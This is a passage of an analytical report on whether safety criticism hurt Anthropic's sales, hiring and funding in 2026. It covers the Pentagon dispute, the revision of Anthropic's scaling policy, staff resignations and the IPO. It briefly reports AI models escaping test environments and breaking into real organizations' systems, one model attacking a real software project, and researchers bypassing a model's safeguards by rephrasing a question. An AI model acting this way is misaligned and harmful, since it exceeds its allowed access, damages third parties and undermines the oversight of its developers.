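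Sympathy probably brought in some customers, but it can't explain most of the growth. The most likely sympathizers are consumers who moved to Claude during the ChatGPT boycott. PitchBook (2026) estimated in June that businesses provided 80% of Anthropic's revenue. The remaining fifth is about $9.4 billion a year, less than a third of the $33 billion Anthropic had added since February. Claude's popularity among programmers better explains the rest.

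The penalties don't seem to have deterred ordinary businesses from using Anthropic. The broadest ban was in force for most of March, yet Anthropic's adoption rate among the businesses Ramp tracks rose by 6.2 percentage points that month, its largest monthly gain of the spring. Most of those businesses probably have no defense contracts, so the increase is little evidence of how the companies that Hegseth was threatening reacted.

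Worried investors had also contacted Anthropic, and Rao warned that the government could undermine their confidence. But investors put in another $65 billion in May, while the Pentagon officially called the company a security risk, so it had not lost its access to money. According to SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure*, the deal valued Anthropic at $965 billion, up from $380 billion in February. That was about 21 times annualized revenue, compared with 27 times in February. Political risk might explain some of the drop, but this ratio usually falls as a young company grows, as OpenAI's did in 2024.

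### Who got the government's business

OpenAI was the first known beneficiary, since it agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network on the night of the ban. On June 15 the Pentagon announced that at least two-thirds of its AI workflows had moved off Anthropic's models and that it would no longer depend on one provider (Roytburg, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*). Roytburg doesn't name the new suppliers, and a count of workflows doesn't show how much money moved. The California court's account of the FDA partner doesn't identify the rival that the partner chose.

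In January Hegseth had ordered department officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract, so whoever took over Anthropic's work had to accept a term that Anthropic had rejected as unsafe. Customers who leave a lab because of criticism can pick a more careful supplier, but the department required its suppliers to accept looser limits than Anthropic's.

Whether that sent business to a less careful developer depends on how care is measured. The classified work went to OpenAI, which has a similar overall grade in the *AI Safety Index*, ranking just below Anthropic. But OpenAI was less willing to refuse the military, although it says its contract has safeguards of its own. Judge Henderson thought the designation would also put pressure on any successor, which would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

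Anthropic didn't lose all of its government work. News reports filed in the California case say that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Department of War, began using Anthropic's Mythos model in the spring. Anthropic also told the court that it was still in frequent contact with several agencies about the model.

### The June order against two new models

On June 12, Anthropic announced that it was taking its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline after the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using them. Unlike the Pentagon's ban, this one arose from a complaint that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak.

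According to media reports that Roytburg summarized, Amazon researchers found they could get Fable to reveal information about software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question, and Amazon took the finding to the White House. Amazon had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic and committed up to $25 billion more, but it also sells competing models. Some analysts suspected Amazon had commercial motives, and others thought the researchers were genuinely alarmed.

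Anthropic called the flaw minor and said that rival models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, would give the same information without any trick. Dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the ability normal in any model that can write secure code. Defenders use that ability to find flaws in their own software. If the executives and Anthropic were right, the order deprived defenders of a useful tool while attackers could still use many other models.

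Of the government's actions against Anthropic, this one comes closest to the harm that defenders of careful labs fear. Amazon found fault with Anthropic's safeguards, and Anthropic had to withdraw its best products while its rivals kept selling theirs. But Amazon complained to officials, who had the power to act. A public complaint would have taken the models offline only if officials or Anthropic had decided to act on it.

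Within days of the order, the cloud analyst David Linthicum told Roytburg that foreign customers might drift toward homegrown models, which in practice would mean Chinese ones because Europe had "no real answer". Those customers would be moving to less careful developers, since the Chinese companies in the *AI Safety Index* all score far below Anthropic. Linthicum also thought OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model because it feared a similar order. If so, the order might have slowed Anthropic's rivals as well.

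Ramp's data on American businesses don't suggest that many customers left Anthropic for good. From April to September, Anthropic's adoption rate rose from 34.4% to 43.8%, and OpenAI's rose from 32.3% to 40.6%. If many firms had left Anthropic for OpenAI over the order, OpenAI should have gained more than Anthropic, but it gained slightly less. However, Ramp changed its method in June, which may have raised both figures, and adoption rates don't reflect spending cuts by firms that remained customers. The data also can't show whether customers outside the US left.

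### The warning to investors

Anthropic warned in its prospectus, published on October 26, that the Pentagon dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, Nolan reported. Customers might delay purchases, decide against them or demand extra protections in their contracts. For example, a contractor might insist on the right to cancel if the government widens the ban, which would make Anthropic's future revenue less secure without reducing current sales.

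Anthropic also warned of lost revenue and business disruption from the government's actions and attitudes toward it, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Attitudes could reduce sales even where the law allows contractors to use Claude, because contractors that want to stay on good terms with officials might avoid Claude if those officials dislike Anthropic for its positions on safety.

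These are risks, not sales that Anthropic had already lost. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) pointed out that companies routinely warn about policy changes. But this warning is more credible than most, because the FDA partner had already done what it describes.

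## Safety advocates' criticism of Anthropic up to mid-2026

The Pentagon punished Anthropic for being too cautious, but safety advocates said it was not cautious enough. Their criticism is a more direct test than the other episodes of whether safety criticism costs labs customers, staff or funding, because Anthropic usually gets the best safety grades and so has the most reputation to lose. Some critics urged engineers not to work there, which is what people who argue for restraint in criticizing labs fear.

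### Lobbying, secret agreements and a hunger strike

Mikhail Samin, an AI safety campaigner, published a long list of accusations against Anthropic in November 2025. He asked people considering non-safety jobs there to think again, and asked its staff to consider giving up work on making AI more capable. One of his main complaints was that Anthropic presented itself as supporting regulation while lobbying against it.

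The biggest dispute was over SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and let the state sue over bad plans before anyone was hurt. Anthropic objected to such early lawsuits and to a new state agency for AI. It argued that best practices were still being researched, so the law should instead hold companies responsible for actual catastrophes. By Samin's count, lawmakers fully met five of Anthropic's nine requests and partly met three. Anthropic then sent the governor a mildly favorable letter but did not formally endorse the bill, which he later vetoed. Samin believes the company would have behaved worse without pressure from its own staff.

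In 2025 Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, warned that New York's RAISE Act could expose smaller companies to multimillion-dollar fines for technical violations. Samin called this false because the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. By February 2026 Anthropic was citing the act as the kind of law its safety policy had helped encourage.

Samin didn't argue that rivals were better. He wrote that other AI companies had behaved much worse over SB 1047 and had been less honest about it, so a reader he persuaded had no reason to buy from them or join them. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed that Anthropic had done some shady things, but complained that "untrustworthy" means little without a comparison to other labs or to companies in general. (Ngo disclosed that about two thirds of his net worth was in OpenAI shares.)

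An earlier complaint did change what Anthropic does. In July 2024 Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, revealed that Anthropic had asked some departing employees to agree never to criticize it and to keep that agreement secret. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, replied that the company was removing such terms and would not enforce the old ones. Anthropic promised in its main safety document, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), not to use such agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns.

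The protests at Anthropic's office were less specific to the company. In September 2025 the activist Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside its San Francisco headquarters for several weeks, demanding that it stop trying to build superhuman AI. Other activists did the same outside Google DeepMind's office in London. Anyone who agreed with them would have avoided every lab rather than switching from one to another.

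### What Anthropic stopped promising

Anthropic adopted its scaling policy in 2023 and described it as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. It set capability thresholds, such as a model's ability to help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. Each threshold triggered a required level of protection against misuse and theft. On February 24, 2026, the company replaced this with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The two texts compare as follows:

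| | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Required safeguards aren't ready | Use equally strong temporary measures, or else withdraw the model or delete it; pause training of equal or stronger models | No general promise to pause |
| Rivals are less careful | Anthropic might lower its requirements, but would admit the overall risk and press the US government to act | Anthropic follows its own plan; the stricter measures are recommendations for the whole industry |
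| Anthropic has a clear lead with a very powerful model | No separate rule | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
| All rivals with such models have strong safeguards | No separate rule | Delay until its own are at least as good |
| Current protections against chemical and biological misuse | Required | Kept whatever rivals do |
| Security against hackers working for governments | Required once AI can dramatically speed up AI research | Recommended for the industry |
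| Public reporting | Summaries when it releases a model | A risk report every three to six months, covering some internal models too |

A model counts as "very powerful" only if it can compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

The old promise was weaker than many people thought, because a footnote contained an escape clause about careless rivals. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI, points out that this clause made every commitment conditional in principle. Before, Anthropic started from strict safeguards and could relax them if others didn't match them. It now starts from looser ones and tightens them if others do or if it is clearly ahead. Williams and Freund also stress that Anthropic didn't lower any protection already in place. A bank using Claude in March therefore had the same safeguards as in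 January.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its tests could no longer show that a model's biological risks were low, but they also couldn't show that the risks were high, which made it hard to persuade governments to act. The US government had shifted its focus to competition and growth. One company might also be unable to achieve some of the later safeguards alone.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, gave a further reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced Anthropic to stop work, so its staff felt enormous pressure to conclude that it hadn't. He thinks they made reasonable calls anyway. He also expected that pausing alone would make Anthropic look "deluded and over-alarmist" and would probably help rivals raise money and recruit.

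Karnofsky's argument is close to the argument for restraint, except that the harm comes from the lab's own caution rather than from its critics. He offers it as a forecast and gives no example of a lab that paused and lost investors. If he is right, investors and recruits care more about a lab's place at the frontier than about whether it keeps a promise to stop, so accusations that it broke that promise shouldn't scare many of them away.

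Critics complained mainly that Anthropic had broken a promise. In a reply to Karnofsky, Habryka wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, had written publicly that the policy's first version implied a commitment to pause, and had scolded a critic for missing it. After the change, Hubinger said he had meant only that the policy drew clear lines, not that the lines would never move. Karnofsky conceded that it had been easy to get the impression of a binding promise, and that Anthropic was responsible for that.

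Habryka considered the old policy unworkable and didn't want Anthropic to keep to it. But he argued that a company should face consequences for breaking a promise, even when breaking it is right.

### Sharma's resignation

Mrinank Sharma had announced his resignation two weeks earlier, on February 9. Landymore reported in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* that Sharma had led the company's Safeguards Research Team since early 2025 and had worked on defenses against AI-assisted bioterrorism. In his letter, he warned that the world was "in peril" from AI and other threats. The American Bazaar quoted the letter's most pointed line about Anthropic, in which Sharma wrote that he had seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions".

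Sharma's letter is mild safety criticism, since in those quotations he doesn't accuse Anthropic of breaking any particular rule. Elliott, who covered the resignation for the British broadcaster LBC, reported that Sharma planned to take a degree in poetry and practice "courageous speech". Anthropic lost an experienced safety researcher, but he did not join a rival. Like Jan Leike at OpenAI, he would probably have left even without the publicity.

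### Who heard it, and who acted on it

Most of the arguments over lobbying and the wording of the policy took place on AI safety researchers' own forums. Sharma's letter reached a wider audience. Fortune (2026) reported roughly a million views in 48 hours, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's post in 2024. At least the complaint about the policy revision reached buyers and investors, probably more of them than any other complaint did, because The Wall Street Journal and Time both covered the revision as a retreat from Anthropic's safety commitments.

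There is almost no evidence for the second link. No customer appears to have said publicly that it left Anthropic, or decided against it, because of Anthropic's lobbying, the revised policy or Sharma's letter. No investor appears to have given any of these as a reason not to invest, and no job candidate appears to have given them as a reason to turn the company down.

That null result is weak evidence, because banks rarely explain why they didn't renew a software contract, and people who decline a job usually tell only their friends. But people who were angry about OpenAI's Pentagon contract cancelled and posted about it within hours. If many of Anthropic's customers had been equally angry in February, a few would probably have said so publicly.

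Buyers who wanted a firm promise to pause also had little to gain by switching, since OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped their own promises too.

The best evidence that the complaint could affect recruits comes from Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee. When Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, suggested that the company had used its old commitments to recruit people worried about safety, Thomas answered that the policy had "definitely played some role", though a smaller one than talk of not pushing the frontier of AI. If a promise helped to attract people, breaking it could put some off, but nobody has published a count of people put off.

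Some early investors had similar expectations. Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who backed Anthropic, believed after talking to Dario Amodei that the company was committed to not advancing the frontier. Samin reported that some people who got this impression now think Amodei went back on his word. But their money was already in the company, and by 2026 Anthropic was raising far larger sums from investors who had other reasons to invest.

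### Two funding rounds

Anthropic raised money twice in the first half of 2026, once just before the policy revision and once three months after it:

| | February 12 | May 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount raised | $30 billion | $65 billion |
| Post-money valuation | $380 billion | $965 billion |
| Lead investors | GIC, Coatue | Altimeter Capital, Dragoneer, Greenoaks, Sequoia Capital |
| Annualized revenue | $14 billion | More than $47 billion |

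The February funding round came after Samin's accusations and the hunger strike, and three days after Sharma's resignation. Sharma's letter evidently didn't change the valuation. Elliott's article about the letter already described Anthropic as a $350 billion company, which matches the round's $380 billion valuation minus the $30 billion of new money. Investors had probably settled the terms by then, so the unchanged valuation is weak evidence of what they would have done with more notice.

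The investors gave commercial reasons. GIC (2026), Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, said the investment would pay for the research, products and infrastructure that had made Anthropic "the market leader in enterprise AI". The Decoder's *Anthropic raises $30 billion, pushing valuation to $380 billion* noted that revenue had grown more than tenfold in each of the past three years. Growth that fast could justify investing regardless of a fund manager's view of SB 1047.

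Only the May round could show whether investors reacted to the policy revision. Cloud companies had already promised about $15 billion of it, including $5 billion from Amazon, according to Quartz (2026). That leaves $50 billion from investors who could have declined to invest.

GIC, Coatue, Dragoneer and ICONIQ, another investment firm, each led or co-led both rounds. They had three months to consider the revision before buying more of the company at about 2.4 times the February price, excluding the new money from the valuation. This is the strongest evidence that the criticism didn't put off Anthropic's investors, but it doesn't prove that they ignored it. A 5% discount for the damage to Anthropic's reputation would have come to nearly $50 billion, and nobody outside the negotiations could have detected it, because revenue had more than tripled since February.

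In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) listed safety research first among the uses of the May funding, ahead of more computing power and new products. The company evidently still thought investors or the public wanted to hear about safety.

### The same day as the Pentagon's ultimatum

Anthropic published its new policy on a Tuesday, the day of Pete Hegseth's ultimatum, and Amodei publicly refused Hegseth's terms on Thursday. Any customers who thought less of Anthropic for giving up a promise had a reason within days to think better of it, because it had refused to drop its two limits on military use.

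The timing seems to have been a coincidence, since Karnofsky had been pushing for the revision since February 2025, but it makes the revision's effect on customers impossible to isolate. Wednesday was the only full day between the new policy and Amodei's refusal, and businesses don't change suppliers in a day. OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival, is a poor comparison because it was facing a boycott by the weekend. Anthropic's adoption rate rose 6.2 points in March, and the revision may have reduced that rise while the sympathy increased it.

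The journalist Garrison Lovely called the revision an inevitable backtracking and said self-regulation had always been a farce, but he also gave Anthropic credit for standing up to the government.

### Trust among safety researchers

Criticism could hurt Anthropic without reducing its sales. Alignment researchers are a small group, and many of them know each other. If they stopped trusting the company, it might get fewer good applicants for its safety teams and less help from outside experts.

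There is some evidence of lost trust. Habryka wrote that Anthropic had failed so often to set reasonable expectations that it was becoming hard not to treat it as an adversary, though he thought Karnofsky's openness might help. Williams and Freund wrote that people might now be less confident in Anthropic's new commitments. Their own first reaction was rather negative, but studying the policy change made them more favorable, mainly because of the new risk reports and published safety goals. They expect Anthropic to regain trust only if it follows through. The changelog in the July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions by July 8. These may reassure people who want the policy to adapt, but they won't reassure people who want it to be binding.

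Morale is harder to judge from outside. Thomas supported the new policy but said he felt something like grief for the original. He also said he and some colleagues had shown poor judgment in presenting the early commitments as ironclad. One employee's account doesn't show that anyone worked less hard or decided to leave.

The revision itself probably did most of this damage, since the people who lost trust were mostly those who had read the old policy closely and relied on it. Critics told others who might have missed the change. There is no sign that people who lost trust went to less careful labs. Habryka wants Anthropic to stop building more powerful models and campaign for a general pause, so people who agree with him are unlikely to apply to xAI.

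Anthropic's influence over other companies and governments may be a larger loss. Eleven other companies had adopted safety frameworks like Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund worry that some will use its retreat as an excuse to weaken theirs without adding new reporting. Karnofsky thought the change might lead regulators either to dismiss companies' safety promises as empty or to conclude that they can't leave safety to the companies.

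## Anthropic after the AI incidents and resignation of summer 2026

Until the summer of 2026, safety advocates mostly criticized Anthropic over its promises and its lobbying. Then the company disclosed that its models had broken into other organizations' computers. In September a researcher quit with a warning that drew far more views than Mrinank Sharma's letter or Jan Leike's complaint. Anthropic sold shares to the public ten weeks later, so investors had to value the company soon after both events.

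### Break-ins during tests

OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had got out of testing environments and into real computer systems (Huamani, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026). Anthropic's July 30 announcement concerned three organizations, and the company had disclosed a fourth case by September 9. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged that its models had acted recklessly but found no attempt at concealment.

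Two of Anthropic's rivals had similar incidents. CNN reported in August that Meta had confirmed that one of its models entered another company's systems during a test. Google confirmed in September that Gemini had done the same to three companies, according to The Indian Express. In October the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project during a test in July. Anthropic called that conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

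OpenAI and Anthropic paused some evaluations while they added monitoring. OpenAI also paused some of its training for two weeks in August, according to Axios. After a research model gained limited internet access, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, as it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

The four developers in these reports are also the top four in the *AI Safety Index*, which gives some credit for disclosure. A lab that tests less, or publishes less about its tests, would attract less criticism for the same behavior, which supports the concern that criticism favors careless developers. Self-disclosure also makes the effect of criticism hard to isolate, because Anthropic's own announcement could alarm a customer who had never heard from a critic.

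### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on September 8 that he was leaving Anthropic. He worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, and had done the same job at OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote on X, adding that both were "gambling with our lives".

The post had more than 115 million views by the next day, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and Fortune (2026) soon put the count above 150 million. That is about 25 times the figure for Leike's 2024 post, though views count the same person more than once. Anthropic's head of alignment reposted Coxon and agreed that people at the company earnestly believe AI could kill everyone. The singer Sheryl Crow joined in. In *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), Semafor's business desk wrote mock risk factors for the labs' coming share sales,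 including one about employees who scare the public "on a random Tuesday". Investors had therefore almost certainly heard the complaint, and many corporate buyers probably had too.

Coxon's case against Anthropic was milder than the post suggested. He told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that pressure to race would force it to cut corners. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he considered the safety work at both Anthropic and OpenAI genuine but inadequate to that pressure. His criticism therefore gave customers who read past the headline no reason to prefer OpenAI.

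Coxon's resignation was a small loss of staff for Anthropic. He had worked there for four months and left two months before any of his shares vested. He still owned shares in OpenAI, so he had nothing to gain from hurting that company either. He said he was leaving the industry, so no other developer gained a researcher. The larger danger for Anthropic was that the post would put off people it wanted to hire, but there are no public figures on declined offers.

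### Why market share would hide the damage

Because the news hit several labs at once, market share is a particularly bad measure of its effects. Suppose Anthropic has 600 customers, OpenAI has 400, and safety news drives away a tenth of each lab's customers. Anthropic then has 540 and OpenAI has 360, so Anthropic's share is still 60%.

Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI to measure the effect of the news fails for the same reason. If each lab would have added 50 customers without the news but added only 20, the gap between them would not change, and an analyst would wrongly conclude that the news had not affected Anthropic.

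If both labs lost customers, each one's adoption rate should still fall, and the share of businesses that pay for any AI might fall too. Kharazian (2026) reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that this share rose 0.66 points in September and another point in October, to 56.8%. More businesses started paying for AI than stopped, even after Coxon's post.

The total would miss firms that dropped both labs and bought from another supplier. Grok's developer, now called SpaceXAI, grew faster than either lab in October. By Ramp's count, the share of AI-buying firms that used platforms offering open-weight models also rose, from 5.8% in June to 6.4% in August. But most firms on those platforms in June were also paying OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026), so few of them can have been replacing the two labs entirely.

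### Ramp's figures, on one method

Ramp changed its method with its June release, so its older adoption rates can't simply be combined with the new ones. In its May release, Ramp put Anthropic at 34.4% of businesses in April and OpenAI at 32.3%. In the June release, it reported that Anthropic had gained 2.5 points in May to reach 41%, while OpenAI had slipped 0.1 points to 39.5%. Subtracting those changes gives revised April rates of about 38.5% for Anthropic and 39.6% for OpenAI.

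The revision therefore added about four points to Anthropic's April rate and seven to OpenAI's. OpenAI's apparent recovery from 32.3% in April to 40.6% in September came mostly from the change in method, since its rate rose only about one point under the new one. Under the new method, OpenAI was still slightly ahead in April, and Anthropic overtook it in May.

From May onward the monthly releases agree with each other to within rounding:

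| Month in 2026 | Anthropic (%) | OpenAI (%) | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 41.0 | 39.5 | |
| June | 42.4 | 39.5 | Government order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| July | 43.5 | 39.7 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6; Anthropic's first disclosure, July 30 |
| August | 43.8 | 39.8 | Meta's incident |
| September | 43.8 | 40.6 | Google's incidents; Coxon resigns |
| October | 44.8 | 40.6 | UK institute's report |

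Anthropic's growth slowed after the disclosures, but it had been slowing already. Its share of businesses in Ramp's sample rose 2.5 points in May, 1.4 in June and 1.1 in July, with almost all of that growth coming before the company told anyone about the break-ins. At July's pace, its share would have reached 46.8% in October, two points above the actual figure, giving it about 4% more business customers in the sample. That shortfall includes the effects of everything that has slowed growth since July, including competition and the shrinking number of firms that had not yet signed up.

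September's figures look most like a reaction to Coxon, with Anthropic flat and OpenAI up 0.8 points. But OpenAI was an odd choice for anyone who believed him, since he had accused it in the same sentence and it had disclosed break-ins of its own. In October, Anthropic gained about a point and OpenAI was flat. Firms on annual contracts couldn't have left so soon, so Anthropic may still lose some customers.

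Firms could also have kept their subscriptions but used them less. The top 1% of spenders provide about 80% of the two labs' business revenue. In August, the first full month after the disclosures, median spending per employee at these firms fell 9.7%, from $7,976 to $7,205. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) attributed the fall to summer holidays, price cuts and a shift to cheaper models, and didn't mention safety as a motive. Some companies that had made cheaper models the default for all their staff told Ramp that those models performed well and cost less.

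The same measure then rose to roughly $9,400 in September and $10,200 in October, so the heaviest users spent more in the weeks when criticism of the labs was loudest. I don't put much weight on the exact size of the increase, because the group is small and Ramp had already revised July's figure from about $7,400 to $8,000.

Business spending on tokens grew slowly at both labs in October, rising 0.5% from September at Anthropic and 2.1% at OpenAI, according to Kharazian. The average price per million tokens fell 21% that month. If Anthropic's prices fell by the same percentage, its customers used about 27% more tokens for almost the same total spending. The difference between the two labs is too small to mean much, especially since OpenAI's revenue fell in Ramp's narrower token data for the four weeks to October 23.

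### Why revenue growth slowed

Anthropic's revenue rose 45% in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, called this "not good growth", which makes sense only in comparison with the second quarter, when revenue grew about 150%. That estimate relies on Stan (2026), *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, which reports revenue of $16.2 billion for the first half of the year. Together with the third-quarter figures, this implies about $4.6 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second.

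Anthropic's growth slowed less in dollars than in percentage terms. Its quarterly revenue rose by about $7 billion in the second quarter and $5.2 billion in the third. Another $7 billion increase would have brought third-quarter revenue to $18.6 billion, $1.8 billion more than the actual figure.

Competition from OpenAI fits the timing well. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July, and partway through the quarter its annualized revenue was up 35%, to more than $40 billion, according to *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users* (2026). Mowshowitz thought Anthropic's models had compared poorly with OpenAI's for a while. OpenAI's growth also counts against safety news as the main cause. If buyers were leaving labs whose models had broken into other companies, OpenAI should have slowed down too, because it had disclosed the same kind of incident at about the same time.

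Price was a problem for Fable 5, Anthropic's best generally available model. It cost about $10 per million tokens, twice as much as OpenAI's flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* reported that in Fable's first month, it made up only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending on Anthropic models. Many buyers chose Opus 5, a cheaper Anthropic model that overtook Fable in business spending soon after its release in late July. Buyers who had lost faith in Anthropic were unlikely to switch to another of its models.

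Prices were also falling across the market. Fortune (2026) reported that businesses paid an average of $1.15 per million tokens in March and 68 cents by early September, a 41% drop. A lab whose prices fell that much would have to sell about 69% more tokens to earn the same revenue.

Fable's data rules also put off some customers. Anthropic told users that it would keep their data for 30 days, and Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market*, reported Kharazian's view that the storage requirements and the cost had both reduced demand for the model. The Trump administration had imposed the retention rules, so these lost sales resulted from government precautions, not public criticism. The loss was probably modest, since doubling Fable's sales without taking any from other Claude models would have raised Anthropic's revenue from businesses by about 11%.

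Many engineers take holidays in August, which may explain part of that month's weakness, but this should have affected OpenAI equally. A shortage of computing power is a possible explanation more specific to Anthropic. WVU's *From the AI Frontier* (2026) reports that the company was rationing access to Claude around the start of August.

The government's June order against Fable doesn't help explain the slowdown. It reduced growth in June, and a weaker second quarter makes the third look better by comparison.

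The remaining possible explanation is the safety news. Coxon resigned with about three weeks left in the quarter. If his post had immediately cut Anthropic's revenue by 5%, the company would have lost about $200 million by the end of September, lowering growth from 47% to 45%. The break-ins could have affected revenue for two months. A 5% loss from July 30 onward would have cost nearly $600 million and lowered growth from 50% to 45%. The revenue figure doesn't rule out a loss of that size, but there is no positive sign of one. Mowshowitz, who often writes about AI risk and has criticized Anthropic's conduct, listed model quality, data retention and the season as explanations, but not safety news.

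### The largest share sale on record

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19. The company and its bankers had planned to charge $70 to $78 a share, but demand let them charge $83 (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, blowing past target range*). *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) put the resulting valuation at about $1.5 trillion.

The public offering raised $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion went to Anthropic and the rest to existing shareholders who sold. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of shares privately at the same price, bringing the total to $119.5 billion, as Anthropic (2026) announced the next day. The initial public offering was the biggest ever, ahead of SpaceX's (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*).

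Investors made these decisions after the break-ins, Coxon's post and the UK institute's report. They still valued Anthropic, excluding the new money, at over 40% more than in May. They also paid about as much per dollar of revenue, with the valuation at about 21 times annualized revenue in May and about 22 times annualized third-quarter revenue in November. Revenue had probably grown further by November, which would bring the November ratio down to May's level or slightly below it.

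Safety news could still have lowered the price somewhat. If investors would otherwise have paid 10% more, Anthropic missed out on about $12 billion. That is 1.5% of the roughly $800 billion it had committed to spend on computing power, and by Mowshowitz's estimate it already had $131 billion on hand.

*The MisAnthropic Statement* came too late to be a fair test of whether safety criticism affected the offer price. Its organizers published it on November 18, the day Anthropic set the price, and most investors had presumably placed their orders by then.

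### What the prospectus warns of

Anthropic published its prospectus on October 26, seven weeks after Coxon's post. Its risk section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). In that section, Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", Nolan reported. It also warned that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, according to SecurityWeek's *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026).

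Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, noted that the filing lists rogue agents, which are AI systems that act against their users' or makers' wishes. Anthropic also listed its candor about AI risk, because opponents might use its public statements against it in court. It named Dario Amodei's standing and its conflict with the government as risks to its reputation. Anthropic also depends heavily on its staff, which Mowshowitz discussed under the heading "Anthropic Is Nothing Without Its People".

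None of this is evidence that Anthropic had lost customers, recruits or investors. American law lets shareholders sue a company that leaves an important risk out of its prospectus, while an unnecessary warning does the company almost no harm. Lawyers therefore list whatever might go wrong, and write "could" and "may" throughout. A warning that bad publicity could make hiring harder would read the same whether or not candidates had turned the company down.

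However, the warnings in the prospectus are slight evidence that the break-ins had not already driven away a large part of Anthropic's business. Chakravorti observed that the prospectus presents the harms as things that might become a cost to Anthropic. A company can get into legal trouble for describing something that has already happened as a mere possibility, so if Anthropic had already lost that much business, its lawyers would have had good reason to tell investors.

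Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety to sound like a normal company. If he is right, Anthropic's managers worried more about investors who disliked caution than about those who wanted more of it.

### Ten days of trading

Anthropic's share price now gives a daily measure of investors' opinion, but it has been volatile. The shares closed at just over $97 on the first day, 17% above the offer price, while the main American indexes fell to seven-month lows. Protesters gathered outside the company's headquarters that day, and critics had released their statement the day before. The first-day rise is a poor measure of how either affected investors, because such rises depend mostly on how cautiously the bankers set the offer price.

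The next morning the shares were falling before the market opened. *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn* (Dina, 2026) cited a worldwide sell-off, worries about Nvidia, and Apple's plans for an AI agent. On November 23 Anthropic's shares fell while the market rose, and *Anthropic Fizzles While the Market Sizzles* (Moadel, 2026) pointed to the company's governance and the number of shares that might come up for sale. A day later the price dropped below $83. *Anthropic Tumbles 9%, Trades Below IPO Price Despite Canaccord's $135 Target* (Moadel, 2026) suggested that the causes were a new rival backed by Nvidia and a warning from a prominent analyst. None of the three articles named safety as a cause, though their explanations were guesses that journalists made within hours.

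The clearest safety news since Anthropic's listing was Amodei's proposal on November 30 for federal oversight of the most advanced AI, including audits and limits on how quickly companies may develop new models. Anthropic's shares rose 15.86% that day, compared with 1.45% for the Nasdaq Composite index, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). Investors evidently didn't panic over the proposed limits. But the shares had already risen about 11% on the previous trading day, and limits that also bound Anthropic's competitors might not hurt it at all.

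ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026) reported that Anthropic's share price was around $122 by December 3. Investors who had bought at the offering despite the criticism were up nearly 50% at that point.

Ten trading days are far too few to measure the effect of criticism on Anthropic's share price. Analysts normally need months of prices to learn how much a share moves on an ordinary day, and Anthropic's moved by 9% or more at some point on about half of its first ten. Only about 9% of Anthropic's shares were sold to the public, so a few large buyers or sellers can shift the price. If a damaging safety report took 2% off Anthropic's value, shareholders would lose more than $20 billion, but nobody could distinguish the drop from the usual daily swings.

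## xAI after the Grok scandals

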